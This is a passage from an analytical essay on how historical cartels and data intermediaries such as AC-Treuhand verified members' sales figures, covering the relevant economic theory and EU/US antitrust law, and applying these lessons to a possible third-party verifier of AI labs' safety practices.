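Each of the same five firms sells 200 tonnes in an average month and makes $350 a tonne more than it would under competition, a gain of $70,000 a month. Suppose a firm values a dollar next month at 99 cents today. The mildest rule that keeps it honest adds 0.0067 percentage points to the chance that the cartel collapses for every tonne by which the total falls short of 1,100. Under this rule, keeping the cartel is worth about $4.2 million to each firm. Hiding 100 tonnes would save a firm $28,000 but add 0.67 percentage points to the risk of losing that $4.2 million, an expected loss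 of about the same amount.

The cartel can collapse even when every member reports honestly. In an average month the truthful total is 1,000 tonnes, 100 short of the maximum, which creates a 0.67 per cent chance of collapse, or about 8 per cent over a year. If demand could reach 1,250 tonnes, honest reports would fall short of the maximum so often that no rule could work, because the repeated risk of collapse would make the cartel worth too little for the threat of losing it to deter lying.

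The condition is stricter for cartels with more members. If every level of demand between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely, the maximum can be up to three times the minimum with three firms, twice with four, and about 1.67 times with five. Harrington and Skrzypacz think many real markets meet this condition, because only unexpected swings in demand count and demand for industrial chemicals is fairly predictable.

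The model also allows for a firm that exaggerates its sales to make the total look healthy. Reports that add up to more than the market could have bought raise the risk of collapse too. In practice, a cartel can ask for the invoices behind a suspiciously high figure. It has no equivalent test for a low one, because a firm cannot prove that it made no other sales.

The model fits the lysine and citric acid cartels in most respects, but its central threat, that the cartel would collapse, is an assumption. Harrington and Skrzypacz found little sign that members discussed what would cause a collapse. They assume that everyone understood that implausible reports or unpaid debts put the cartel at risk, and the Roche chairman's warning in 1991 is consistent with that. In the model nobody lies, but Ajinomoto did. The theory therefore explains why the lying stayed within limits better than it predicts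 honest reports.

### What an audit adds

An audit gives a firm a more direct reason to report honestly. Suppose a firm hides 160 tonnes on which it would owe €300 a tonne in compensation. It saves *S* = €48,000. If the auditor has a probability *p* of finding the hidden sales, and discovery costs the firm *F*, then lying does not pay when

*pF* > *S*

With *p* at 0.6, *F* must exceed €80,000. That includes the €48,000 the firm has to pay after all, so the penalty on top must exceed €32,000.

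If a cartel only corrects the figure and collects the debt, *F* equals *S*. The inequality then fails whatever the value of *p*, and a dishonest firm has nothing to lose by trying. The records of the tin stabilizer cartel show corrections after the audits of 1987, but it is unclear whether any firm also paid a penalty. Embarrassment and lost trust may have served as the additional penalty. Harrington similarly notes that compensation is hardly a punishment if a firm only gives back what it oversold.

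So the auditor determines *p*, and the other members have to impose *F*. They can't set *F* as high as they like, because a firm will leave the cartel rather than pay more than its membership is worth. If *p* is only 0.1, *F* must exceed €480,000 to stop a firm from hiding a debt of €48,000, and a small member might well refuse to pay that much. A cartel therefore can't always make up for a weak auditor with harsher penalties.

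The maximum *p* depends on what the auditor sees. A firm can hide a sale by withholding the invoice, and Ajinomoto's memo suggests that a company could also hide tonnage in a foreign subsidiary. An auditor would probably do better with production and stock records, because an unreported sale would leave stock unaccounted for. Harrington and Skrzypacz accordingly treat an audit as a "noisy signal" of sales.

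Even a noisy signal can help, because the threat of collapse then doesn't have to deter cheating alone. Harrington and Skrzypacz leave the combination of reports and audits to future research, but the example suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose each of the five firms expects to lose $140 for every tonne it hides, after allowing for the chance that the auditor misses it. The threat of collapse then has to offset only the other $140 of the $280 the firm would save. A milder rule is enough, and the chance that an honest cartel collapses falls from about 8 per cent a year to about 3.

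### Did auditors make cartels last?

AC-Treuhand's client cartels lasted a long time, but auditing may not have been the reason. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) is the best statistical test of what held cartels together. It studied 81 international cartels that broke American or European law, which lasted 8.1 years on average. It estimates how various practices changed the risk of a "natural death", in which the members fell out, lost the market to outsiders or reported the cartel themselves, rather than being broken up by the authorities.

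About 80 per cent of the cartels exchanged information to monitor their members, but this had no significant effect on the risk of natural death. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that the practice was so common that its absence mostly reflects something unusual about the market. The third of cartels that had compensation schemes were significantly less likely to die naturally. The 19 per cent that retaliated against cheats were significantly more likely to die naturally, probably because a cartel that resorts to punishment is already in trouble.

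These results reveal little about auditors, because a cartel counts as monitored whether its members swapped self-reports or hired a third party to check them. And the data record only whether a cartel ever used a practice, so the stabilizer cartels would be coded the same in 1990, when they had audits, as in 1998, when they didn't. This could also make compensation schemes look more effective than they were, since a cartel that lasts 15 years has more time to adopt one than a cartel that lasts two.

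Good cooperation may also lead cartels to hire auditors, rather than result from it. To hire an auditor, rivals have to agree on a fee, on common definitions and on letting an outsider into their offices. A group that can do this was probably cooperating well already, which would make auditors look more effective than they are. If cartels mostly hire auditors when trust is poor, auditors would instead look less effective than they are.

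In the preliminary paper *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication*, Zhou (2012) tried to get around this problem with data on 135 cartels that the Commission had discovered. About 41 per cent of them combined reports with compensation, as the lysine cartel did. In a simple comparison, these cartels lasted no longer than the rest. Zhou then used the number of national languages among a cartel's members to isolate the system's effect. Junior managers usually handled the routine figures, and they would have found this harder without a common language. The system was in use in 47 per cent of single-language cartels, compared with 30 per cent of those with three languages and 36 per cent of those with four or more. Using this method, Zhou estimated that the system cut the likelihood of a breakup more than sevenfold.

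That is a very large effect, but the estimate assumes that languages affect how long a cartel lasts only by making the system easier or harder to run. This assumption is hard to accept in full, because managers who can't talk easily will also struggle to agree on prices or settle a quarrel. Zhou tried to rule out other explanations of this kind, such as distance and cultural differences. Even if the result is right, it is about reports and compensation together, whether or not anyone audited the reports.

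All of this evidence comes from cartels that the authorities caught. Harrington warns that these may be the less effective cartels, that prosecutors may favor easy cases, and that the Commission's decisions give mainly the prosecution's side. Levenstein and Suslow add that very short-lived cartels may go unnoticed, which would make cartels appear to last longer on average than they do. Audits probably distort the sample further, since they create records that help investigators prove a case. An unrecorded agreement between a few firms that trusted one another might never appear in the data.

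A long life is also a poor measure of honest bookkeeping, as four of the best-documented cases show.

| Cartel | Outside check on the figures | Signs of cheating or false reports | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorbates | Published export statistics, for Japanese members only | "Grey material" | 1978–1996 |
| Tin stabilizers | Annual audits until about 1996 | Corrections after the first audits | 1987–2000 |
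| Citric acid | Swiss auditors | Accusations of cheating from mid-1993 | 1991–1995 |
| Lysine | Auditors of some kind | Sales hidden by Ajinomoto and, by its own account, Cheil | Early 1990s–1995 |

The citric acid and lysine cartels had auditors and lasted only a few years, but that doesn't show the auditing failed, because a whistleblower set off the investigation in each case. The citric acid cartel was already in difficulty by then because Chinese producers were expanding, a problem no audit could have fixed. The cartel's share of world output fell from 70 per cent to 52 per cent between 1992 and 1994.

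The sorbates cartel is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that a cartel needs verified figures. Its members knew that some reports were false and could estimate by how much, yet they kept meeting until 1996. When Hoechst sold more than the others thought it should in 1981, they moved their autumn meeting forward to June rather than start a price war or send for an auditor. After 1981 the Japanese members even stopped compensating one another, at the request of Chisso, which had just had to buy 60 to 70 tonnes from a rival because it had exceeded its quota.

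## How much did cartel members need to see of one another's figures?

AC-Treuhand's pink papers showed every producer how far each of the others was from its quota. Some other cartels gave their members much less information, and a few deliberately hid individual figures. If collusion only worked when rivals could see one another's figures, the cartel precedent would be little use to AI labs, which have secrets to keep.

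More information helps cartel members detect cheating and set the best price for current conditions, but it also helps a member that wants to cheat choose when and where to do it. Economists used to follow Stigler in thinking that more information could only strengthen a cartel, because it exposed cheats, and American merger guidelines still relied on this view in 2010. A theoretical argument for it was that if all the members see the same figures, they can agree to ignore any that would cause trouble, so extra information is useless at worst. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, object that firms also learn things privately, and nobody can make a firm ignore what it alone knows.

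### Choosing the moment to cheat

Suppose a cartel has two members, A and B, and each agrees to sell only in its home country. Each year, a country's market is either busy, and the home firm makes a profit of €10 million, or slack, and it makes €4 million. Each market has a 90 per cent chance of staying as it was the year before, independently of the other. If A enters B's country and slightly undercuts B, it takes B's profit for a year. B always notices, and from then on sells at cost in both countries, so neither firm makes a profit again.

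If A cheats, it therefore gives up all its future profits at home. Suppose A values a euro next year at only 60 cents today, partly because the authorities may end the cartel before then.

| What A knows about B's market last year | A's expected gain from entering | What A loses if its own market was slack last year | What A loses if its own market was busy last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €7.0 million | €8.3 million | €12.7 million |
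| It was busy | €9.4 million | €8.3 million | €12.7 million |
| It was slack | €4.6 million | €8.3 million | €12.7 million |

A never gains by entering B's market if it knows nothing about B's sales, but if the firms exchange sales figures, A will enter as soon as its own market has had a slack year and B's has had a busy one. The figures don't help B catch A, because B would notice the entry anyway.

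In this example, firms that value next year's euro at between about 56 and 63 cents will keep the agreement only if they exchange no figures. Secrecy makes no difference to more patient firms, which would cooperate anyway, or to less patient ones, which would cheat anyway. Sugaya and Wolitzky likewise proved that, under their assumptions, better information about rivals never lowers the patience a cartel needs and may raise it. In their model the home price also varies with demand, so a cheat can learn from a rival's figures how low it has to bid as well as when.

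The theorem depends on three main assumptions:

- A firm always knows when another member has entered its home market.
- To set the best price at home, a firm needs to know only its own costs and its own market.
- The firms know one another's costs, so they can punish a cheat as harshly as possible. (Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a version in which costs are completely hidden and no firm ever prices below cost.)

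The result depends mostly on the first assumption, that a firm will notice an intruder in its market. Sugaya and Wolitzky also analyzed two firms that might not notice, where better information both raises the chance of detection and reveals more about the rival's demand. The cartel was easiest to sustain with a moderate amount of information. A firm that knows nothing about its rival's market can risk trying to take sales there, because the rival will notice only if the attempt succeeds. A firm that knows everything will try only when it is sure to succeed. With a moderate amount of information, a firm that cheats may be caught without having gained any sales.

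The same economists have found conditions under which full transparency is best for a cartel. These conditions hold in standard models where firms repeatedly choose how much to produce, or set prices for somewhat different products, as long as demand curves are straight lines. So the older view is still right for many markets. It probably also fits AC-Treuhand's clients, which competed for buyers across Western Europe and could not always tell which rival was responsible when their market share fell.

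### Four levels of disclosure

An intermediary that has collected everyone's figures can pass on more or less of them. The table starts with the most revealing option.

| What members see | What a member can infer | What punishment it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's sales by customer | Who took which customer, and which of a rival's accounts are worth stealing | Members can make the culprit hand back that customer or give up a similar one |
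| Each member's deviation | Who is over quota and by how much and, if quotas are in tonnes, each firm's total sales, but not who its customers are | The culprit pays compensation in proportion to the excess |
| The industry total | Its own share, and whether the other members as a group have gained on it | Unless there is other evidence about who cheated, only a punishment that falls on everyone, such as a price war |
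| A bare statement that someone has deviated | That one of the others cheated, but not which one or by how much | The same, and members cannot adjust it to the size of the offense |

Rahman (2014) explains in *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree* that if members cannot identify who cheated, even statistically, they can discourage cheating only by punishing everyone. A run of bad luck can then bring down a cartel in which no one has cheated, as in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model.

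The ranking is by how much of each firm's business the others can see, but a message that reveals less can still be more useful. In the worked example of quotas, firm A was 30 tonnes over, B was 10 under and C was 20 under, so the total was still the planned 1,000 tonnes. From the total, B could work out that its share had fallen from 30 to 29 per cent, but not whether A or C had gained. A would know that it owed compensation and that nobody else could prove it. A statement saying only that someone had deviated would at least warn B and C that the cause was cheating, provided that whoever made it had seen the individual figures.

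The more members a cartel has, the less its total sales reveal about each one. If two firms sold 1,000 tonnes between them and one sold 600, it knows that the other sold 400. With three firms and the same total, one that sold 500 tonnes knows only that the other two sold 500 between them. Two of the three can still work out the third's sales by sharing their own figures. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, mention a 1999 case in which Japan's competition authority would not allow titanium sponge producers to exchange even a total, because there were only two of them. In a cartel of two, a statement that someone has deviated also tells the innocent member who it was, even if it names no one.

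Even with three members, a member can sometimes work out both of the others' sales from the total. Suppose each home market buys 1,000 tonnes in a busy year and 400 in a slack one, and A has had a slack year. If the total is 1,800 tonnes, A knows that one of the other two markets was busy but not which. If it is 2,400, A knows that both were busy. Sugaya and Wolitzky avoided this in one of their examples by assuming at least four firms and pairing the markets so that a boom in one always comes with a slump in the other, which keeps the total constant. A cartel whose members see only that total can sustain the highest possible profits with less patience than one whose members see every firm's prices and sales.

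### A calculator passed round the table

The best-known case of restricted disclosure comes from the cartel in isostatic graphite, a strong, fine-grained graphite used in shaping metal molds and making semiconductors. The European Commission's *Specialty Graphite* (2002) covers agreements between the producers from July 1993 to February 1998. At meetings in Italy, local managers worked out the size of the Italian market by passing round a calculator, to which each added their own company's sales. Three of the companies described this practice to the Commission, which concluded that it revealed only the total and not each company's volume.

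On an ordinary calculator, the second person would see what the first had typed. The first person could have prevented this by starting from a secret number and subtracting it at the end. Some cryptographic methods of adding up secret figures use the same idea.

The managers were fairly open with one another in other ways. According to one producer, UCAR, they told one another the prices they had been quoting to each customer, and often quarreled about who had lowered them. In July 1995 they listed sixteen major customers and agreed to freeze each company's share of the sales to them. At the international meetings, producers frequently exchanged records of their shipments, and the European Commission found that this allowed them to monitor sales in detail and detect deviations. These records could be false too. At a meeting in November 1997, after complaints about low prices from the Japanese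 producer NSCC, another Japanese firm explained that the reported volumes had been lower than the real ones.

Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the calculator in support of their theory because the Italian group divided up customers as well as hiding sales. The support is weak, since the cartel's main aim was to fix minimum prices and its senior managers were sharing much the same kind of information that the calculator kept from their colleagues in Italy.

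The copper plumbing tube cartel fits the theory better. It ran from 1988 to 2001 in a European industry worth about €1 billion a year. Its members protected one another's home markets, and in each country a designated "market leader" set the price and watched for intruders. At first, each producer reported its deliveries by country to one person, who compiled them in a spreadsheet. From January 1998, they reported to the World Bureau of Metal Statistics, which sent back only totals. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's reading, the members exchanged less detail as their cooperation grew stronger.

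They also point out that intruders were easy to spot, because each country required its own certification label on the tubes. But the Commission could confirm the labeling rules only until 1995, almost three years before the switch to totals. The labels therefore can't explain why the cartel felt able to give up individual figures in 1998, though the market leaders may have had other ways to notice foreign tubes by then.

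Two firms in a cartel may need to know little about each other's sales. Merck and Rhône-Poulenc Biochimie, the only two makers of pharmaceutical-grade methylglucamine, agreed not to compete for each other's customers. They exchanged some sales figures orally, but never systematically, and Merck believed that each firm had half the world market when its own share was around 65 per cent. The cartel still lasted throughout the 1990s. Merck's mistake did little harm because each firm would have noticed the loss of one of its own customers.

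The few other cases include the plasterboard producers whose consultant returned only a total, and the makers of low-density polyethylene, who used a consulting firm in the same way. Sugaya and Wolitzky identify four cartels as relying heavily on restricted disclosure. Three of the four also kept to home markets or divided up customers, as did 10 of the 20 other cartels in Harrington's survey. The difference is in the direction Sugaya and Wolitzky predicted, but it is not statistically significant, and they call the classifications highly subjective.

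Cartels may have had simpler reasons to hide individual figures. A member may report more willingly if its rivals will not see its numbers, an explanation Sugaya and Wolitzky accept as plausible. Another possible reason is that firms under investigation can defend themselves by saying they did not share much information, as Wolitzky told MIT News. These cartels were plainly illegal whatever they did with their statistics, but the members may still have wanted the statistics to look harmless.

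### What a mediator can do in private

So far the intermediary has given every member the same message, but it could also give each member a different one. Game theorists study this using a mediator, a disinterested party that receives reports in private and gives each player confidential advice, which the player is free to ignore. This role is broader than the mediation of disputes that AC-Treuhand offered. A mediator can keep one member ignorant of what another is about to do, whereas members who communicate openly all hear the same thing.

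Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2021), in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, studied a bidding ring that chose the winner of each auction in advance. When members worried that a designated loser might defect, the ring kept the winning bid secret from the losers. Kawai and colleagues explain that this made it harder to undercut the winner accurately, so a loser that defected might still fail to win.

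Suppose a designated loser could do a job for $80,000 and knows that the winner will bid $98,000. By bidding just below that, the loser makes almost $18,000. Now suppose the winner is equally likely to bid $98,000 or $90,000, and the loser doesn't know which. A bid just under $98,000 succeeds half the time, for an expected profit of about $9,000. A bid just under $90,000 always succeeds but earns a little less than $10,000. The most the loser can expect to make by cheating has fallen by almost half. In exchange, the cartel sometimes has to accept a lower price than it could have charged.

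Keeping the timing of prices secret can have the same effect even when demand and costs never change. In another example in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, firm 1 can charge a low price, which keeps firm 2 out of its market, or a high price, which earns more but attracts firm 2. Firm 1 is so impatient that it will charge the low price only if it can charge the high one in the next period. If firm 2 can see prices, it waits for a low price and enters in the next period, when it expects a high one. A mediator can prevent this by telling firm 1 to alternate between high and low prices without telling firm 2 the order. Firm 2 then never believes a high price is more than 50 per cent likely, so it stays out.

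This proves that privacy can help, but gives little indication of how often it does. The published proof works only if both firms value next period's profit at between 14.8 and 14.9 per cent of today's, although Sugaya and Wolitzky say that a more complicated arrangement would widen the range. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2016) had earlier found a condition under which two players can never do better than with a mediator and a full view of each other's actions. The alternating prices are an exception.

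Rahman uses secret advice to solve a different problem, that of the unknown culprit. In cartel terms, suppose two firms have promised to limit their output, and neither can see what the other produces. They see only the market price, which tends to be higher when more of them keep the promise but also moves by chance. The mediator then works as follows:

1. It privately tells each firm what to do. The advice is nearly always to limit output, but occasionally it tells a firm to sell freely.
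2. After the firms have acted and seen the price, it announces what it told each of them.
3. If it told A to limit output and B to sell freely, a high price counts as evidence that A obeyed, and A gains future profits at B's expense. A low price has the opposite effect.

A never knows in advance whether B has received the opposite advice, so it has to limit its output every time. If the mediator announced its advice beforehand, A would obey only when it knew it was being tested. The penalty moves profit from one firm to the other, so the two don't have to destroy their profits in a price war. The scheme's only cost is that the firms sometimes sell freely.

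Rahman argues that such episodes may be essential to collusion, although an outsider would see them as unpunished cheating. Lawyers for accused companies often present them as proof that a cartel did not work.

The scheme works if the price is informative enough to distinguish the obedient firm from the other. Where it isn't, Rahman's mediator waits longer before judging the firms. It keeps a secret score for each firm over a block of time and announces the scores at the end. The cartel then punishes any firm below a set threshold. A longer block provides more evidence, so an honest firm is less likely to be punished for bad luck. The scores must stay secret until then because a firm that knew it was safely above the threshold could cheat for the rest of the block.

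*The Power of Communication* (Rahman, 2014) shows that both methods sustain collusion among firms that choose their output and see only a noisy price. Earlier theorists had argued that collusion was impossible in this setting. An online appendix shows that the second method can succeed in cases where the first fails because the cartel cannot tell which firms obeyed.

As far as the evidence shows, real intermediaries did nothing so elaborate. AC-Treuhand gave all its clients the same deviations, and Rahman warns that a trade association is at most part of the communication system that the theoretical mediator represents. The theory also assumes that the mediator always follows the agreed rule. That is a strong assumption about a hired firm, because a member that sees only its own advice cannot check what the others were told.

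Software could come closer to the theory. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary, such as a shared pricing algorithm, that observes demand and decides how much of it to reveal to competing firms. The most profitable policy is to reveal the exact level of demand when it is low, but only that it is high otherwise. Firms are most tempted to undercut one another when demand is highest, and this policy keeps them from knowing when that is.

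## When is it illegal to collect and share rivals' data?

AC-Treuhand never sold any peroxides or stabilizers, and its defense rested on that fact. The argument went roughly as follows:

1. EU competition law, in what is now Article 101, bans agreements between firms that restrict competition.
2. A firm can restrict competition only in a market where it could otherwise compete.
3. AC-Treuhand did not compete with the producers, in their market or in any related one.
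4. Its own contracts with them were for services, such as compiling statistics and hosting meetings.
5. So the producers broke the law and AC-Treuhand did not.

The courts accepted that AC-Treuhand was in a different business from its clients. They had to decide whether a firm can restrict competition in a market where it does not compete, and whether a contract for services can be part of a cartel.

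### AC-Treuhand's two court cases

In July 2008 the EU's second-highest court, then called the Court of First Instance and now the General Court, ruled against AC-Treuhand in the peroxide case (T-99/04). The court's press summary, *A consultancy firm which has contributed to the implementation of a cartel* (2008), explains that an agreement exists when firms show a "concurrence of wills", even if they don't all sell the same product. AC-Treuhand had organized meetings and hidden evidence, and the court found a sufficiently definite and decisive causal link between this work and the loss of competition in peroxides. A firm that plays only a minor or passive part is still liable for the whole infringement, although its small role can reduce the fine.

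The EU courts consider what a facilitator knew and intended, because a causal link alone would also cover a hotel that rents a meeting room to a cartel. The Commission must prove that the firm meant its own conduct to contribute to the members' shared aim. It must also prove that the firm knew what the members were doing, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. AC-Treuhand could hardly deny either, since it calculated the deviations and collected the incriminating papers at the end of each meeting.

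Busscher, Herz and Vedder object in *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* that AC-Treuhand wanted only to earn consulting fees, not to raise the price of chemicals. That seems to confuse motive with intention. AC-Treuhand may not have cared what stabilizers cost, but its clients were paying for a quota system that worked, so it had to want the system to work.

In February 2014, AC-Treuhand also lost in the General Court over the stabilizer cartels, and it appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. On 21 May 2015, Advocate General Wahl proposed that AC-Treuhand should win. Advocates general are members of the court who can propose a solution before the judges decide a case. According to Lexgo's *Advocate General Wahl issues Opinion on liability of cartel facilitators* (2015), Wahl concluded that a consultancy cannot be liable for facilitating a cartel if it operates neither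 on the cartel's market nor on a neighboring one. He mainly argued that AC-Treuhand did not compete with the producers, so it had no competition of its own to give up. He also noted that the United Kingdom had passed legislation to deal with the same problem.

The Court of Justice disagreed on 22 October 2015 (C-194/14 P). It found nothing in the wording of Article 101 that limits the ban to firms active on the affected market. It also reasoned that the ban would be less effective if AC-Treuhand were right, because nobody could stop a firm from actively helping to restrict competition as long as it did its own business in other markets. The court refused to treat AC-Treuhand's work as "mere peripheral services" because it was directly linked to the cartels' aims. According to a Commission statement reproduced in WiredGov's *Antitrust* (2015), the court also confirmed that AC-Treuhand's service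 contracts were themselves illegal agreements.

Busscher and colleagues think the court exaggerated, because the producers would have remained liable whatever happened to AC-Treuhand, and the EU's legislators could have written a rule for facilitators. But they accept that the ruling makes the ban more effective, partly because a facilitator that faces a fine has its own reason to report the cartel and seek leniency. This is a significant concession, because an intermediary knows more about the cartel than most of its members do.

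Their complaint about fair warning is stronger. AC-Treuhand argued that nobody could have read Article 101 as covering a firm like itself. The court replied that judges may clarify the law case by case if the result is reasonably foreseeable, even if a firm needs a lawyer to foresee it. But the precedents the court cited all concerned cartel members, and the stabilizer cartels ended in 2000, three years before the Commission first fined AC-Treuhand. The Commission had, however, found in a 1980 decision on Italian cast glass that a consultancy had infringed the ban, although it imposed no fine. AC-Treuhand's efforts to hide the papers show that it knew its clients were breaking the law, but not necessarily that it knew it was breaking the law itself.

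### ICAP and the limits of liability

Busscher and colleagues ask whether AC-Treuhand would still have been liable if it had only added up data or provided a place to meet. A later case partly resolves this question. ICAP was a broker in yen interest-rate derivatives, contracts whose value depended partly on yen Libor, a benchmark that averaged the estimates a panel of banks submitted each day. In 2015 the Commission found that traders at different banks had colluded in pairs to influence the benchmark, forming seven cartels, and that ICAP had helped six of them. Among other things, ICAP had sent misleading predictions to panel banks that were not part of the scheme. The Commission fined it €14.96 million.

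In 2017 the General Court applied the same test of knowledge and intention and upheld most of the findings against ICAP. It struck out one of the six infringements, between UBS and RBS in 2008, because the Commission had not proved that ICAP knew RBS was involved. A broker that helps one trader manipulate a benchmark may be breaking other laws, but it facilitates a cartel only if it knows, or should have realized, that rivals are acting together.

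The General Court also annulled the fine because the Commission had not explained how it reached the figure. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2019. A facilitator has no sales of the cartel's product on which to base a fine, so the Commission has to set the amount another way and justify it.

Under ICAP, an honest verifier would not be liable merely because two labs secretly used its published findings to fix prices. Its defence would be much weaker if its staff had heard the labs discuss prices and continued their work anyway.

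### Collecting data lawfully

Plenty of firms collect rivals' figures without breaking the law. For about three decades, American companies that wanted to be safe could follow a recipe. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of US antitrust law, had set it out in policy statements on health care, and McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges* notes that all industries came to rely on it. The agencies would not normally challenge an exchange of prices or costs if it met these conditions:

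- A third party managed the exchange.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five firms contributed to each statistic, none accounted for more than 25 per cent of it, and no recipient could identify a particular firm's figures.

The last condition prevents the kind of subtraction described in the previous section. If one firm supplied 70 per cent of the data behind an average price, the average would mostly reflect that firm's price.

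A firm outside this "safety zone" might have done nothing wrong, but it had no assurance that the agencies would leave it alone. The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the FTC followed that July. National Law Review's *Justice Department Changes Antitrust Policies* reports that the department's Doha Mekki, in the speech announcing the change, questioned whether it was enough to take the usual precautions, including third parties, aggregation and three-month-old data. Mondaq's *Out With the Old* adds that the department did not plan to replace the guidance and instead pointed firms to its recent enforcement actions.

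A second set of guidelines, issued in 2000, covered collaboration between competitors in general. The agencies withdrew it in December 2024, also without a replacement, and advised businesses to consult the statutes and case law, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should cover but released no draft, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July. American firms have therefore had to rely on court decisions and the government's arguments in particular cases.

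The European Commission's current guidelines on cooperation between competitors (the "horizontal" guidelines), adopted in 2023, treat some exchanges as restricting competition "by object", so the Commission doesn't have to prove any effect on the market. Examples include exchanges about current and intended prices, current and future production capacity, commercial strategy, and the features of future products that matter to consumers. The guidelines set no fixed age at which data become harmless, because a three-month-old price may be out of date in one market but still in force in another. Sharing carries less risk if the figures are aggregated so that nobody can trace them to one firm, or if customers can obtain the information as easily as competitors can.

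Exchanging data through a third party can still be illegal in the EU, but a third party can help keep the exchange lawful. The Commission suggests that firms with a legitimate reason to pool sensitive data use an independent trustee or a "clean team", a small group of staff who take no part in commercial decisions and are bound by strict confidentiality duties.

### The case against Agri Stats

In September 2023 the US government sued Agri Stats, an Indiana firm that collected figures from competing processors of chicken, pork and turkey. The case is the best recent evidence of how American enforcers see data intermediaries. The government argued that the exchange of information itself reduced competition, so it did not need to show that the processors had agreed on prices or quotas.

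Agri Stats's service resembled AC-Treuhand's in some ways. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Agri Stats took data directly from processors' accounting systems, audited them, and sent back reports that usually named and ranked every company. Some reports were weekly, with data 6 to 13 days old. A processor could see that it ranked fifth of six on the price of a particular cut, and how much more it would earn by charging the national average. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to grocers, restaurants or farmers.

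The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that the reports showed to be low as to cut one that they showed to be high. If the reports had only helped firms to match the market, the two rates should have been similar. Rysman also estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 per cent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 per cent after processors of those meats stopped taking part. These figures come from one side's expert, and no trial tested them. MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge John Tunheim refused to decide the case in Agri Stats' favor without a trial because too many facts were in dispute.

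The two sides reached a settlement on 7 May. Under the proposed judgment, Agri Stats must end its sales reports, stop reporting most data on individual companies and plants, and offer nearly all its remaining reports to any interested buyer in the United States. A monitor would supervise it for up to seven years. In June, the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) opened a 60-day comment period, and the court must then decide whether the settlement is in the public interest. An order of 18 May requires Agri Stats to follow the terms in the meantime.

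| | Former US safety zone | Proposed Agri Stats judgment | AC-Treuhand's tin stabilizer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | Over three months | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days after any production decision the data reflect | Under a month in some cases |
| Firms contributing | At least five | At least three | Five in 1995 |
| Largest contributor | 25 per cent | 70 per cent | 58.8 per cent (Ciba's quota in 1990) |
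| What recipients see | Aggregates | Averages for the industry or for each quarter of it | Each member's deviation |
| Who can obtain it | No rule | Buyers as well as processors | Members only |

The rules in the Agri Stats column on the number and size of contributors apply to statistics that cover at least half the sales of a type of meat. They are looser than the old safety zone's rules, and the government seems to have relied more on letting buyers see the reports. Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting* quotes a critic, Hepner, who thinks this could backfire because processors can now avoid the ban by publishing more of their data. Hepner also objects that Agri Stats may keep receiving sensitive information.

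The Justice Department's analysis lists reliability among the features that make an information exchange more dangerous, and gives the example of a trusted third party that audits the data and discloses where they came from. True reports are more useful for collusion than false ones, so the kind of audit that makes a safety finding more convincing would also make a leaked launch plan more harmful.

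### What could an AI verifier pass on?

The usual precautions would not help a verifier much. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division are four companies, one fewer than the old minimum of five. More importantly, a lab deciding whether to adopt a costly safety measure wants to know whether each rival has adopted it, and an industry average wouldn't show that. The verifier has to report on each lab by name, so its legal safety depends mainly on what it reports. No court or agency has ranked the possible findings by legal risk, but American and European principles suggest an order.

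| Finding | Relevant consideration | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail against a public safety standard | Says little about prices or plans, and customers can see it too | Lower |
| Whether a lab ran a promised test on time | Same, if the model is already on sale | Lower |
| Detailed test scores for a released model | Rivals can often run similar tests, but scores may reveal product quality | Moderate |
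| How a safeguard works, or how it failed | May help to fix a danger, but may also let rivals copy a product | Moderate |
| Release dates | Commercial strategy | Higher |
| Prices or planned discounts | The classic subject of a cartel | Higher |
| Plans to buy or build computing power | Future production capacity | Higher |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Features of future products | Higher |

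The timing of a finding can move it down the table. Suppose a verifier tests each new model in the two weeks before its launch and immediately tells the other labs the result. They can infer from a pass that a launch is days away, and from a fail that they have more time. Either could affect when they release their own models and what they charge. The verifier can avoid this by publishing the result on launch day, or by reporting on all the labs together at fixed dates. The second method works only if the reports leave out unannounced models.

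The verifier will still learn far more than it reports. Holding confidential data from several rivals is not illegal in itself, but a verifier would be wise to keep staff who see one lab's plans away from that lab's rivals, and to end any meeting where labs start discussing launches or prices.

### Waiting for the verifier's approval

Passing on results is less of a legal problem than agreeing what to do about them. A Lawfare article quotes a leading lab as saying that it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. If several labs agreed not to release any model until a verifier had approved it, that agreement might itself restrict competition.

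A safety agreement between AI labs to delay launches would, in one sense, obviously restrict competition. Each lab would give up its freedom to decide when to launch, and customers might wait longer for better products. Article 101 specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. (Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.) That agreement made cars dirtier, whereas a safety agreement would aim to make AI safer, but in both cases rivals decide together how fast a technology should advance.

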